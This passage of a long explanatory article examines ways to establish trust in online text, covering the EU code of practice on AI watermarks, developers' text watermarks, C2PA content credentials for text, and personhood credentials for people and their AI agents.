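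Article 50 does not prescribe a technique. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code as voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with Article 50.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final version, signatories must usually put at least two kinds of machine-readable mark on images and sound. Plain text can't carry signed metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). In the worked example, a detector would miss more than 30% of marked texts shorter than that.

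Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if running the detector costs them a lot. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each one in turn. They can do this in several ways:

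- a standard interface that passes each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs
- another method that achieves a comparable result

Publishers are exempt from labelling AI text if it has been through human review or editorial control and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. They must document their review procedures but need not record each review. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

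The exemption lets a publisher identify who is responsible for a text instead of disclosing that a machine generated it. A newspaper can publish an edited chatbot draft without a label because readers know whom to hold responsible. The chatbot's provider still has to mark the draft, so the published article may contain a watermark that readers don't know about.

### Which developers now mark their text

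Google was the first to watermark text on a large scale. It was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by the time Dathathri and colleagues published their paper in October 2024, and it has since released the code. But Aaronson complained in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that Google had restricted access to its detector, which made the watermark of little use to colleagues who wanted to know whether students were cheating.

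Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future versions of its model, Claude, would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The mark contains no information about the user. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, notes that users see no label and cannot turn the watermark off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 supported models, including many released before August. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable for six of them under non-standard settings. Text carries the watermark whether a customer uses Claude directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

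OpenAI followed on 5 October with textGrain, the watermark Li worked on. It limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark can use, which makes the loss of variety easier to control. OpenAI said it would add the mark by default to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers elsewhere who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface can choose whether to turn it on.

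The two companies have thus interpreted their position differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The machine-learning researcher and author Raschka wondered why, since the watermark needs no retraining and a company could apply it only to European users. One person replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. According to Garina's summary, the AI Act also covers providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output, which supports that concern. OpenAI's approach shows that a regional limit is technically possible, but it also means that an article generated with ChatGPT in Chicago can reach readers in Paris unmarked.

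Other large developers have made the same commitment. The European Commission counted 103 signatories to the providers' section of the code on 18 November 2026, including Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

Ordinary readers cannot yet check most of these marks. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI limits its detector to researchers and institutions it has approved. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* justifies this caution by describing text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

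### What a mark can and cannot settle

A missing mark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose half of new pages contain AI text, and detectors find marks on 60% of those pages and on almost none of the others. An unmarked page then still has a 29% chance of containing AI text. If detectors find marks on only 20% of the AI pages, the chance is 44%, slightly below the 50% a reader would assume without checking.

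Wider adoption will improve these figures for the average page, but people who want to hide their use of AI can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Supporters don't claim that watermarks will stop them, and Aaronson conceded in 2022 that enough effort would defeat his scheme. In an essay that Aaronson recommended in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still expects watermarking to do more good than harm. The case for watermarking is strongest for people who would use AI openly or carelessly but wouldn't make an effort to hide it, and there may be a great many of them.

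Open-weight models are the largest gap. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Separate software picks each word and adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model controls that software. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce in these conditions. A company that sells access to an open-weight model in Europe still has to mark the output, but regulators can do little about someone who runs one at home. Researchers could try to build the watermark into the model itself, but the final code of practice relaxed its requirements for doing so.

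A detected mark shows only that a model was probably involved at some point. In the worked example, an average of 0.55 could come from an ordinary essay in which a model had rewritten half the words, or from a technical article that a model had written in full, if only 20% of positions offered a real choice. Anthropic therefore warns that a watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

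When someone asks Claude to translate an essay they wrote, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the ideas and argument are the person's. This may be acceptable under Article 50, which covers text that AI has altered as well as text it has generated. But a teacher or employer who treated the mark as proof of cheating would be mistaken. Li told China Science Daily that a watermark can help trace a text's origin but cannot show how much of it a person wrote.

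Each key also detects only its own model's marks. Anthropic's detector will not recognise text from ChatGPT, so someone with an anonymous article has to ask several companies. This is inconvenient and also produces more false alarms. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, about 18% of human-written texts will be flagged by at least one. To bring the total back to 1%, each detector would need a stricter cut-off, and the share of marked 200-word texts it catches in the worked example would fall from 70% to about 30%. A signpost that names the right detector would avoid this, because the reader would need only one test. An interface that passes each text to every company would still run all the tests, so it would have the same problem.

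Rewriting weakens a watermark because it replaces the word choices that contain the pattern. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. It adds that text in which every word has changed is arguably no longer AI-generated. That argument works only if a person did the rewriting, since text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated. Aaronson cites a theoretical result suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be completely foolproof.

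People might also forge marks, which could do more harm than removing them. A forged mark could make a person's writing look machine-written and give others an excuse to dismiss it. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery among the weaknesses that researchers are still studying.

The risk of forgery is one reason for developers to keep their watermark keys secret. When the key is secret, a reader who wants to check a watermark has to send the text to the company that holds the key, or to someone the company has approved, and trust the answer, whereas a browser can check a website's signature by itself.

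## The case for signing what publishers release

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, so supporters of signing conclude that nobody will ever mark all the fakes and that honest publishers should mark what is genuine. Publishers have a reason to cooperate, because a newspaper wants readers to know which reports are its own. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that a priority must be "certifying reality itself" as AI content spreads.

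Signatures can also be checked without the secrecy that limits watermarks. A reader's software does this with the publisher's public key, which a forger cannot use to sign anything.

Most of this work now uses Content Credentials. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built a first prototype in 2019 and co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. The coalition writes the standard behind Content Credentials, and its members include Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

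### What a Content Credential contains

Suppose a newspaper publishes an 800-word report on the closure of a bridge. To sign it, the newspaper's software builds a small file called a manifest. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) divides the manifest into three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the report, such as which program created it and what edits followed.
- **The claim** is a list of those assertions.
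- **The claim signature** is a digital signature on the claim, which the software makes with the signer's private key.

Every ordinary manifest needs an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the manifest to the report. The second assertion uses a hash, a short string that software computes from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

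One assertion contains the hash of the report, the claim contains a hash of every assertion, and the signature covers the claim. If someone changes "closed" to "open" in the report, its hash no longer matches. If they replace the hash too, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature fails. They could replace the whole manifest, but they would have to sign the new one with a different key.

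The manifest also includes the signer's certificate and those of any authorities between the signer and a trust anchor. The checking software follows this chain much as a browser does for a website. If the chain ends at an anchor on a trust list the software uses, C2PA calls the manifest "trusted". A fraudster can easily produce a manifest that is "valid" but not trusted, which means that the signature works and nobody has altered the record, but no authority on the list vouches for the signer.

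Certificates expire, often long before people stop reading an article. Without a time stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. When the newspaper signs its report, its software can request a time stamp from a separate organisation, a time-stamping authority, which signs a statement that the signature existed at that moment. Software that reads the report in 2040 can then check whether the certificate was in force in 2026. The stamp shows that the report existed by a certain time, but not when someone wrote it.

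A certificate authority can also revoke a certificate early, for example if someone steals the private key. The signer can attach a recent confirmation from the authority to the manifest, showing that the certificate is still valid. Without one, the checking software may query the authority online. C2PA makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which item someone is viewing.

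### Who decides which signers to trust

C2PA keeps its own trust list, introduced in January 2024 with version 2.0 of the specification. The list covers certificate authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software, such as cameras and editing programs. The same version removed the features that identified people in the record, a step the specification's history describes as a "philosophical change". A credential that validates against this list therefore identifies the product that signed the content, but readers need another list to learn which newspaper published it.

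*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), a reply to common criticisms, describes how organisations join C2PA's conformance programme. Any certificate authority that follows C2PA's certificate policy may apply, as may makers of signing and checking products. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that they meet the requirements, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. For signing products, the certificate authority examines the product's design and its security in use, then records a security level in the certificate. Checking software can use that level to treat a well-protected server differently from an ordinary laptop.

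Critics have objected to C2PA's reliance on certificates. The coalition replies that the certificate format has been in wide use for more than 30 years, and that browsers and signed PDF files depend on it. This is a good answer to the technical objection. But C2PA set up a separate list of approved issuers because it wanted to control who could issue credentials for media, and the new list doesn't have the track record of the older ones. Until 2025, C2PA maintained an unofficial list internally.

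The coalition also defends how it governs itself. It has over 300 member organisations and individuals, an 11-member steering committee, and technical groups that are open to any member and decide by consensus. It concedes that it has not commissioned an independent review of the specification, but points to public reviews by the US standards institute NIST and by a group of intelligence agencies that includes the National Security Agency.

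Readers do not have to accept C2PA's choices. The specification recommends that checking software let users add other trust anchors, and it allows a private "address book" of individual signers whom the user trusts. As with the root key of the domain name system, people outside the system ultimately decide what to trust. In practice, most readers will probably use whatever list comes with their browser or phone.

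### Why text is difficult to sign

Photo, PDF, Word and e-book files have room for extra data, so the credential can travel inside them. Plain text is just a sequence of characters, with no separate place for extra data. In September 2025, C2PA still listed text among the formats that couldn't hold a credential and recommended storing the manifest separately. Version 2.3 of its specification, which followed in December, added a way to put the manifest inside plain text.

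There are now three methods. Encypher, which says it wrote C2PA's text specification, has published software for all three, following version 2.4.

For a web page, the publisher puts the manifest, or a link to it, in the page's head, a part of the code that browsers don't display. If the manifest itself is in the page, the hash covers the rest of the code, so a publisher who changes a headline or a menu has to sign the page again.

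For program code, configuration files and similar documents, the publisher can put the manifest or a link to it in a comment, between lines that mark its beginning and end. According to the software documentation *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the hash for this method covers the exact bytes of the file. Even a change in how the file stores line breaks would make the check fail.

The method for plain text uses invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors. They have no shape of their own and normally determine which form of the preceding character software displays, such as a plain or a colourful heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. The publisher's software converts the manifest into selectors and adds them to the end of the text. A 10,000-byte manifest would add 10,000 invisible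 characters to a bridge report with about 5,000 visible ones.

The hidden characters can survive copying and pasting, unlike a manifest in a page's head. To check the text, software sets them aside, converts the visible text to a standard encoding and computes its hash. The conversion is needed because a letter such as é can be stored in two identical-looking ways, and copying may change one into the other. According to the same documentation, the specification allows this method only when no other is feasible.

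People who work on Unicode have objected to C2PA's method. In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee responsible for the standard that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's binding rules on how variation selectors may combine with other characters. The committee had recently considered a proposal for two control characters to declare AI use in a text. It broadly agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in a layer above the text, and that similar schemes, such as invisible language tags, had failed before.

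The reviewers worried mainly that invisible characters can break search or prevent letters from displaying correctly. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to do either. They make no recommendation, but ask, among other things, whether Unicode should work more closely with C2PA.

The objection matters because C2PA depends on other companies' software to preserve the characters. If this use of them is non-conformant, developers have little reason to preserve them, and a program that removes stray invisible characters will delete the credential. Constable and Hadley suspected that the EU's AI Act had encouraged C2PA to find a solution for plain text, but the EU's code of practice eventually required only a watermark for plain text.

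### What happens to a signed article when people share it

Suppose the newspaper signs its bridge report as a web page, with the manifest in the page's head, and also offers a plain-text copy with the manifest in invisible characters. The table shows what happens to each version.

| What someone does | Signed web page | Signed plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the original | The check succeeds | The check succeeds |
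| Copies the whole text into an empty document | The credential is lost | The check succeeds if both programs keep the invisible characters |
| Quotes the second paragraph | The credential is lost | The credential is lost |
| Quotes the last paragraph, with the hidden characters | The credential is lost | The credential is present, but the hash does not match |
| Pastes the whole text into a chat, under a question | The credential is lost | The credential is present, but the hash does not match unless software separates the report from the question |
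| Asks a chatbot for a summary | The credential is lost | The credential is lost |

The check fails both when someone honestly quotes the last paragraph and when a forger attaches the newspaper's hidden characters to a different text. A reader can't tell from the failed check which has happened, and should treat both texts as unsigned. The manifest may still name the signer, so a careful reader could look for the original on the newspaper's website.

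The newspaper's signature doesn't cover a summary, because the hash depends on the exact wording. The chatbot's provider could instead sign a new manifest for the summary and list the newspaper's report as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for earlier content that contributed to the new item. The provider's software would check the report's credential at that point and record the result. A reader would have the provider's signed statement that its chatbot worked from the real report, but no evidence that the summary was faithful.

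C2PA generally deals with lost credentials by keeping a copy of the manifest in an online store. It finds the copy through either an invisible watermark containing a reference number or a fingerprint, a code that stays nearly the same after small changes to the content. Fingerprint matches are only approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. A fingerprint might help someone trace a copied article but is unlikely to help with a single quoted sentence that could appear in many places.

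These losses weaken the case for signing text more than the case for signing pictures. On the newspaper's own website, the browser has already checked the site's certificate, so a signature on the article adds little for most readers. The signature would be most useful after the text leaves the site, but it tends to disappear at that point. It can still help when files move intact, for example from a news agency to a newspaper, into an archive, or to an AI system that downloads complete pages.

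### The list of verified news publishers

C2PA's list identifies products, so the news industry has made its own list of organisations. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, runs the Verified News Publishers List. Publishers apply to the IPTC and prove their identity, and a certificate authority then issues them a certificate. The programme began in 2024 with the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. By May 2026 the IPTC had named three more publishers, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle and the news agency Agence France-Presse, and others were applying.

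The IPTC states in *Media Provenance* that it "makes no claims about the truth of the publisher’s content", and its certificates imply no judgement of a publisher's editorial position. This restraint is sensible because a body that certified accuracy would have to judge every story, and governments or rivals would have reason to press it to remove publishers they disliked. A reader who sees that the BBC signed a report still has to decide how far to trust the BBC based on its reputation.

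The list isn't yet much help with text. The IPTC's examples on *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* are videos and still images, and the site does not mention signed articles. Verification software also has to load the list before it can recognise these publishers' certificates, and the IPTC is still working to get more developers to load it.

With so few signers, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Suppose 90% of the articles circulating under newspapers' names are genuine, and forgers can never obtain a valid signature. If only 5% of genuine articles are signed, an unsigned article still has an 89.5% chance of being genuine. If 95% are signed, that chance falls to 31%. Signing becomes much more useful as more publishers adopt it, provided the signatures are preserved when articles are copied.

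But widespread signing would also make readers more suspicious of honest people who can't sign. Young and colleagues expect people to grow sceptical of content without provenance as credentials become common. They give the example of citizens who record human rights abuses without access to the right tools. A small local newspaper with no technical staff could face the same problem.

### A camera that signed an image it had not taken

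Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault eight days later. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that a flaw in one shooting mode let his camera sign an image taken with a camera that had no credentials. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates issued for it.

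The revocation did not solve the problem immediately. Cameras that already had certificates could keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Credential-checking software also kept accepting Horshack's images because it did not look for revoked certificates by default. When he turned that check on, the images failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic.

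C2PA distinguishes its specification from the products that implement it, and argues that the conformance programme exists to catch bad implementations. This is a fair reply to the fault in Nikon's camera. It is less convincing about the checking software, because C2PA's own specification makes the online query optional. There is a good privacy reason for that choice, but a reader whose software skips the query may accept a fake even after the manufacturer has disowned it.

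Revoking a certificate can also invalidate the signatures on genuine material. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their images were no longer valid, although most of those images were presumably ordinary photographs. C2PA's rules can be more selective, because a signature with a trusted time stamp from before the revocation date can remain valid, but the certificate authority must know when the misuse began. If a thief used a newspaper's key for two weeks before anyone noticed, the authority would have to backdate the revocation to the theft, and the newspaper would have to re-sign the real articles it had signed in those two weeks.

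The same kind of failure could happen in a newsroom without anyone stealing a key. Horshack's camera used a genuine key to sign data that hadn't come from its sensor. A newspaper's signing software would sign a false article if an intruder slipped one into the publishing system.

### When a check deserves confidence

Young and colleagues studied which results a checker could safely show to the public for media with a signed credential, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, all linked to a stored copy of the manifest. Each of the three can pass, fail or be missing in various ways, and the team identified 60 combinations that errors and attacks could produce. In 20 of them, a checker could establish with high confidence that the file was the one the signer had signed and that nobody had altered its record.

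In those 20 combinations, either the file still has a valid credential whose hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint is never enough, because it also matches files that differ slightly from the original. The figure of 20 in 60 counts kinds of result, some much more common than others, so it is not a success rate. As long as few publishers use credentials, the checker will usually find nothing.

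High confidence also requires a secure place to sign. Young and colleagues assumed that a company had created and signed the media on well-protected servers. They concluded that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide the same assurance, because its owner controls it and has time to tamper with it. They recommended that manufacturers put the signing key in a separate, protected part of the hardware.

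They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. In one example, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI edited the picture, and a website reduces this to a label saying "AI". Viewers then dismiss a photograph that is genuine in every important respect. In the opposite attack, someone uses a stolen certificate to sign an AI-generated picture with a false statement that it came from a camera.

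Young and colleagues recommend countering the misleading label by showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. To guard against stolen certificates, they want prompt updates to trust lists and accurate security levels. They also advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker signals to investigators. That would prevent some misunderstandings, but people outside those companies would have less evidence to question a result.

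The report covers images, sound and video, and excludes text on the grounds that the methods were less mature there. Some of its findings still apply to text. A matching hash is just as strong for an article as for a photograph, and the reversal attack that exploits crude labels needs little adaptation. If a reporter's software used AI to correct a comma, a website could label the whole article "AI". C2PA has allowed records to point to particular passages in PDF, Office and e-book files since November 2023, so a better display could show that only the comma had changed.

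Recovering a lost credential through a watermark is much harder for text. The watermarks that AI developers now use depend on a model choosing the words, so a journalist's own article has none. These watermarks also don't contain a reference number that leads to a stored manifest.

Publishers have one advantage over camera owners, because they can sign articles on a protected server. But a secure camera's signature is also evidence that its sensor recorded the image. No device can provide equivalent evidence of how an article was written, since a reporter can paste or retype a chatbot's draft into the newspaper's editing software. The signature on the bridge report would show that the newspaper published those exact words, but the reader would have to trust the newspaper about who or what wrote them.

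## The case for proving that a person is behind the words

A newspaper can sign its articles as an organisation, but most people who post reviews, comments and forum answers have no organisation behind them. Supporters of proof of personhood argue that readers of such posts mainly need to know whether a distinct person is behind each one and can answer for it, and that it matters much less whether that person used a chatbot to write it. For example, a hundred complaints about a faulty kettle still represent a hundred unhappy customers if each customer used a chatbot to write one. They may represent no customers at all if a rival manufacturer posted them from a hundred accounts, even if someone wrote every word by hand.

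### One person with many accounts

Computer scientists call the manufacturer's trick a Sybil attack, after a bestselling book about a patient with sixteen personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks that keep copies of a file on several computers in case some are faulty or hostile. The copies offer no protection if one attacker controls all the computers. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for each identity, an attacker can present more than one, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

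Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something neither could do alone. Suppose a forum admits any computer that solves a hard puzzle within an hour. Someone with 500 times the computing power of the weakest member can solve 500 puzzles in that hour and open 500 accounts. If the forum tests newcomers at different times, even a slow computer can open any number of accounts, one after another.

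Writing used to be a rough test of whether a different person was behind each account, because it took effort to give many accounts a convincing history. If an ordinary member can write five good posts in an evening and someone with a language model can produce 5,000, the model's user can pass for a thousand members. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who ran fake personas used to rely on crude automation or on paid workers in low-wage countries. Even crude methods could do a lot of damage. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator that was consulting the public on internet rules.

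Watermarks would not stop all such campaigns. A network of AI-run accounts can repost and "like" things that real people wrote, and then there is no AI text to detect.

### How a personhood credential works

As a defence, Adler and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials, which would prove that someone is a real and distinct person without revealing who. Their proposal has two requirements:

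- **A limit:** each issuer gives a person at most one credential.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms:** a person can use the credential on many sites, but neither the sites nor the issuer can connect those uses, even if they share their records.

The design relies on two things Adler and colleagues thought AI could not do: pass as a person offline and forge advanced cryptography. They sketched one way to build it. Suppose Maria wants to join a forum that accepts passport-based credentials.

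1. Maria proves to the issuer that she holds a valid passport, and the issuer checks that nobody has already used that passport to enrol.
2. Her phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
3. The issuer adds her public key to its list of valid keys and records that the passport has been used.
4. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds the private key to one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one.
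5. Her phone also sends a number, called a nullifier, that it computes from her private key and the forum's name. The forum stores the number and checks that it is new.

The proof in step 4 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple example involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides both balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

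The nullifier enforces the limit. If Maria tries to open another account on the forum, her phone computes the same number and the forum rejects her. The proof also has to show that the number comes from her key, or she could make up a new one each time. A dating site has a different name, so it receives a different number, and nobody can tell from the numbers that they belong to the same person. If Maria breaks the forum's rules, the forum can block her number so she can't return with that credential.

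On a forum with 1,000 honest members, a manipulator with 500 accounts controls a third of all accounts. A limit of one account per person reduces that share to 0.1%. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, the manipulator can get three accounts, only 0.3% of the total.

This provides limited accountability. The forum can exclude Maria, but someone she defrauds can't sue her, because the credential doesn't reveal who she is. Sites can still track her through her browser.

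### Who decides that someone is a person

The forum relies on the issuer to check that each key belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and each gives the credential a different trust anchor.

| Basis of the credential | Trust anchor | How the issuer looks for duplicates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state's records | Checks whether anyone has used the document before | The state refuses someone papers or invents people |
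| Body measurements | The scanner and the record of earlier scans | Compares each new scan with earlier ones | Someone tampers with the scanner, or two people's scans match |
| Vouching | The people whom the system or user trusts at the start | Looks at who vouches for whom | A dishonest group vouches for invented people |

Governments have an advantage because most people already hold their documents. The chip in a modern passport contains data that the issuing state has signed, so a private company could build a credential on it without running its own identity checks. But IPTF, a project on the website of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that people can get strong evidence such as a passport only if a government cooperates. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or give them to agents under invented names.

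The European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing official documents and confirming facts about the holder, could become the largest system of this kind. It is mainly meant for identification, so a personhood credential would be only one possible use. Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official saying in December that practically no country would meet the deadline. He may have meant certified wallets, since the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups consider the safeguards unready and fear that the wallet could make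 Europeans easier to track.

World ID, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known biometric scheme. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris, and the system checks that the iris hasn't been enrolled before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company that first developed it. Adler and colleagues thank one of that company's staff for his contributions but say they endorse no particular system. World ID announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and had passed 10 million users by June 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

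The newsletter essay *One Human, Once*, by anderl100, lists Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and the Philippines among the countries that have banned or halted the scans. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the destruction of data from more than 300,000 people. Bavaria's data protection authority also forced the deletion of German records. Tinder, Zoom and Docusign still announced partnerships with World in April 2026.

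Biometric checks also become harder as a scheme grows, because each newcomer's scan has to differ from everyone else's. If scans from two different people match once in a billion comparisons, a system with 10 million people enrolled would wrongly reject about 1% of honest newcomers as duplicates, and one with a billion enrolled would reject 63%. A stricter standard for a match would reject fewer honest people but let more cheats enrol twice. Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a company's own scanner has no hidden way to create false enrolments. World has published the Orb's designs, which helps, but outsiders can't tell from the designs whether every Orb is built to match them.

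The third approach, vouching, needs no state or company. Users of PGP, an encryption program, sign one another's public keys, usually after meeting in person. This creates a web of trust in which each user starts from people they know and decides how far to rely on those people's judgement. In *How Do We Prove Humanity?*, Beej (2023) suggested a similar "Web of Humanity", in which people would sign a key to confirm that its owner is human. He recognised that dishonest members could vouch for AIs, but thought those accounts would be far from honest users in the web and so earn less trust.

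Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" explains why distance may not be enough. If a system accepts anyone whom five existing members vouch for, five dishonest members can bring in as many invented people as they like, who can then vouch for more. Later schemes try to limit the damage by looking for groups with few links to the rest of the network. Even honest vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have only one credential. Maria's colleagues could vouch for one key and her chess club for another.

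The web of trust has also had trouble attracting users. In a 2019 comment on the Linux news site LWN, *I'm having difficulty understanding*, the reader madhatter recalled that Werner Koch, who wrote the PGP-compatible program GnuPG, thought the web of trust was inherently broken. Koch's reasons were that only some technical people understood it, its signatures revealed who had met whom, and it did not scale.

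*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes another method, the "pseudonym party", at which people gather in person and each receive one token. If all the parties are held at the same time, nobody can attend two. This solves the problem Douceur identified with testing newcomers one after another, but it excludes anyone who can't attend.

### People who lend or sell their credentials

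A verified person can paste a chatbot's text into every post. Adler and colleagues accept this, because they want to limit how many people someone can pretend to be, and a single account can't make its own posts look popular. A credential also isn't evidence that a post is true.

Handing over the credential itself is more damaging. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to establish that online identities are real and distinct, notes that nothing can stop someone who properly obtained a personhood token from selling it. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes that World ID's guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

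They recommend credentials that expire quickly or require holders to prove their identity again periodically. They also expect the limit to raise the price, since each person has only one credential per issuer to sell. If credentials sold for $20 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, and the buyer would have to pay again when the credentials expired. That would be too expensive for most spammers but might not deter a government trying to influence an election. The price could also be much lower where people are poor and have little use for the sites involved.

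The privacy rules make such a market harder to detect. If one buyer holds 10,000 credentials, a site sees 10,000 unrelated numbers, and the issuer sees nothing. Sites would still have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as accounts that post at all hours.

### Exclusion, power and anonymity

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. If a site makes credentials optional but gives verified posts more prominence, people without credentials still lose influence. Accepting several kinds of issuer is better, because someone without a passport may be able to use a biometric scheme or find people to vouch for them. It also gives users an alternative to an issuer they distrust.

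Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that the main danger comes from the rule of one identity per person, whether passports or biometrics enforce it. Zero-knowledge proofs hide Maria's accounts from the sites and the issuer, but they don't protect her from a government or employer that can coerce her, as the trade news site Biometric Update reports. In the design above, anyone who forces her to give up her private key can compute her nullifier for every site and ask each site which account it belongs to. If each site allows her only one account, she can't keep a second, harmless one to show whoever is coercing her.

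In Buterin's ideal system, N identities would cost N². If one identity costs $1, a whistleblower could have two for $4, but a manipulator would have to pay $100 million for 10,000. He concedes that this is difficult, and thinks that having several kinds of issuer, none of them dominant, would come closest. A person could then get a few identities but not thousands. This is close to what Adler and colleagues recommend, since their limit applies to each issuer separately. However, a site then couldn't promise its readers exactly one account per person.

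### AI agents that act for a verified person

Companies are now extending these credentials to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include checks on agents. Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an agent could prove that it acts for a real person without naming them. If the agent cheated, a site could suspend that person's right to use verified agents. The site could also recognise that twenty agents bidding in an auction all work for the same person.

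Delegation of this kind fits the view that the tool doesn't matter as long as someone is responsible. But readers of a verified account would then know only that a person had authorised the agent, not that anyone had read a particular post before it appeared. A site that wants conversation between people would need a separate rule against agents. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would be hard to enforce against a user who signs up in person and then lets an agent take over.

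## The case for institutions with a reputation to lose

Someone who misuses a personhood credential loses only an account, and readers never learn who it was. Supporters of institutional reputation want a trust anchor with a public name and more at stake. A newspaper that publishes a false report can lose readers it took decades to win, whether a reporter or a language model wrote the report. These supporters see a technical mark, such as the signature of a publisher on the IPTC's list, mainly as a way to find out whom to hold responsible.

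### How a reputation can keep a publisher honest

Economists model this argument as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again. Suppose a newspaper earns an extra p each year because readers trust it. Deceiving them once would bring in an extra g, but they would find out within the year and never trust the newspaper again. The newspaper values later income less than income now. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of one euro next year, allowing for the chance that the newspaper will have closed by then.

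A newspaper that deceives its readers gives up pδ next year, pδ² the year after, and so on. The endless series adds up to pδ / (1 − δ), so honesty pays when

pδ / (1 − δ) ≥ g

If p is €1 million and δ is 0.9, future trust is worth €9 million. An advertiser's offer of €2 million for a dishonest article would be too low, but €10 million would be enough.

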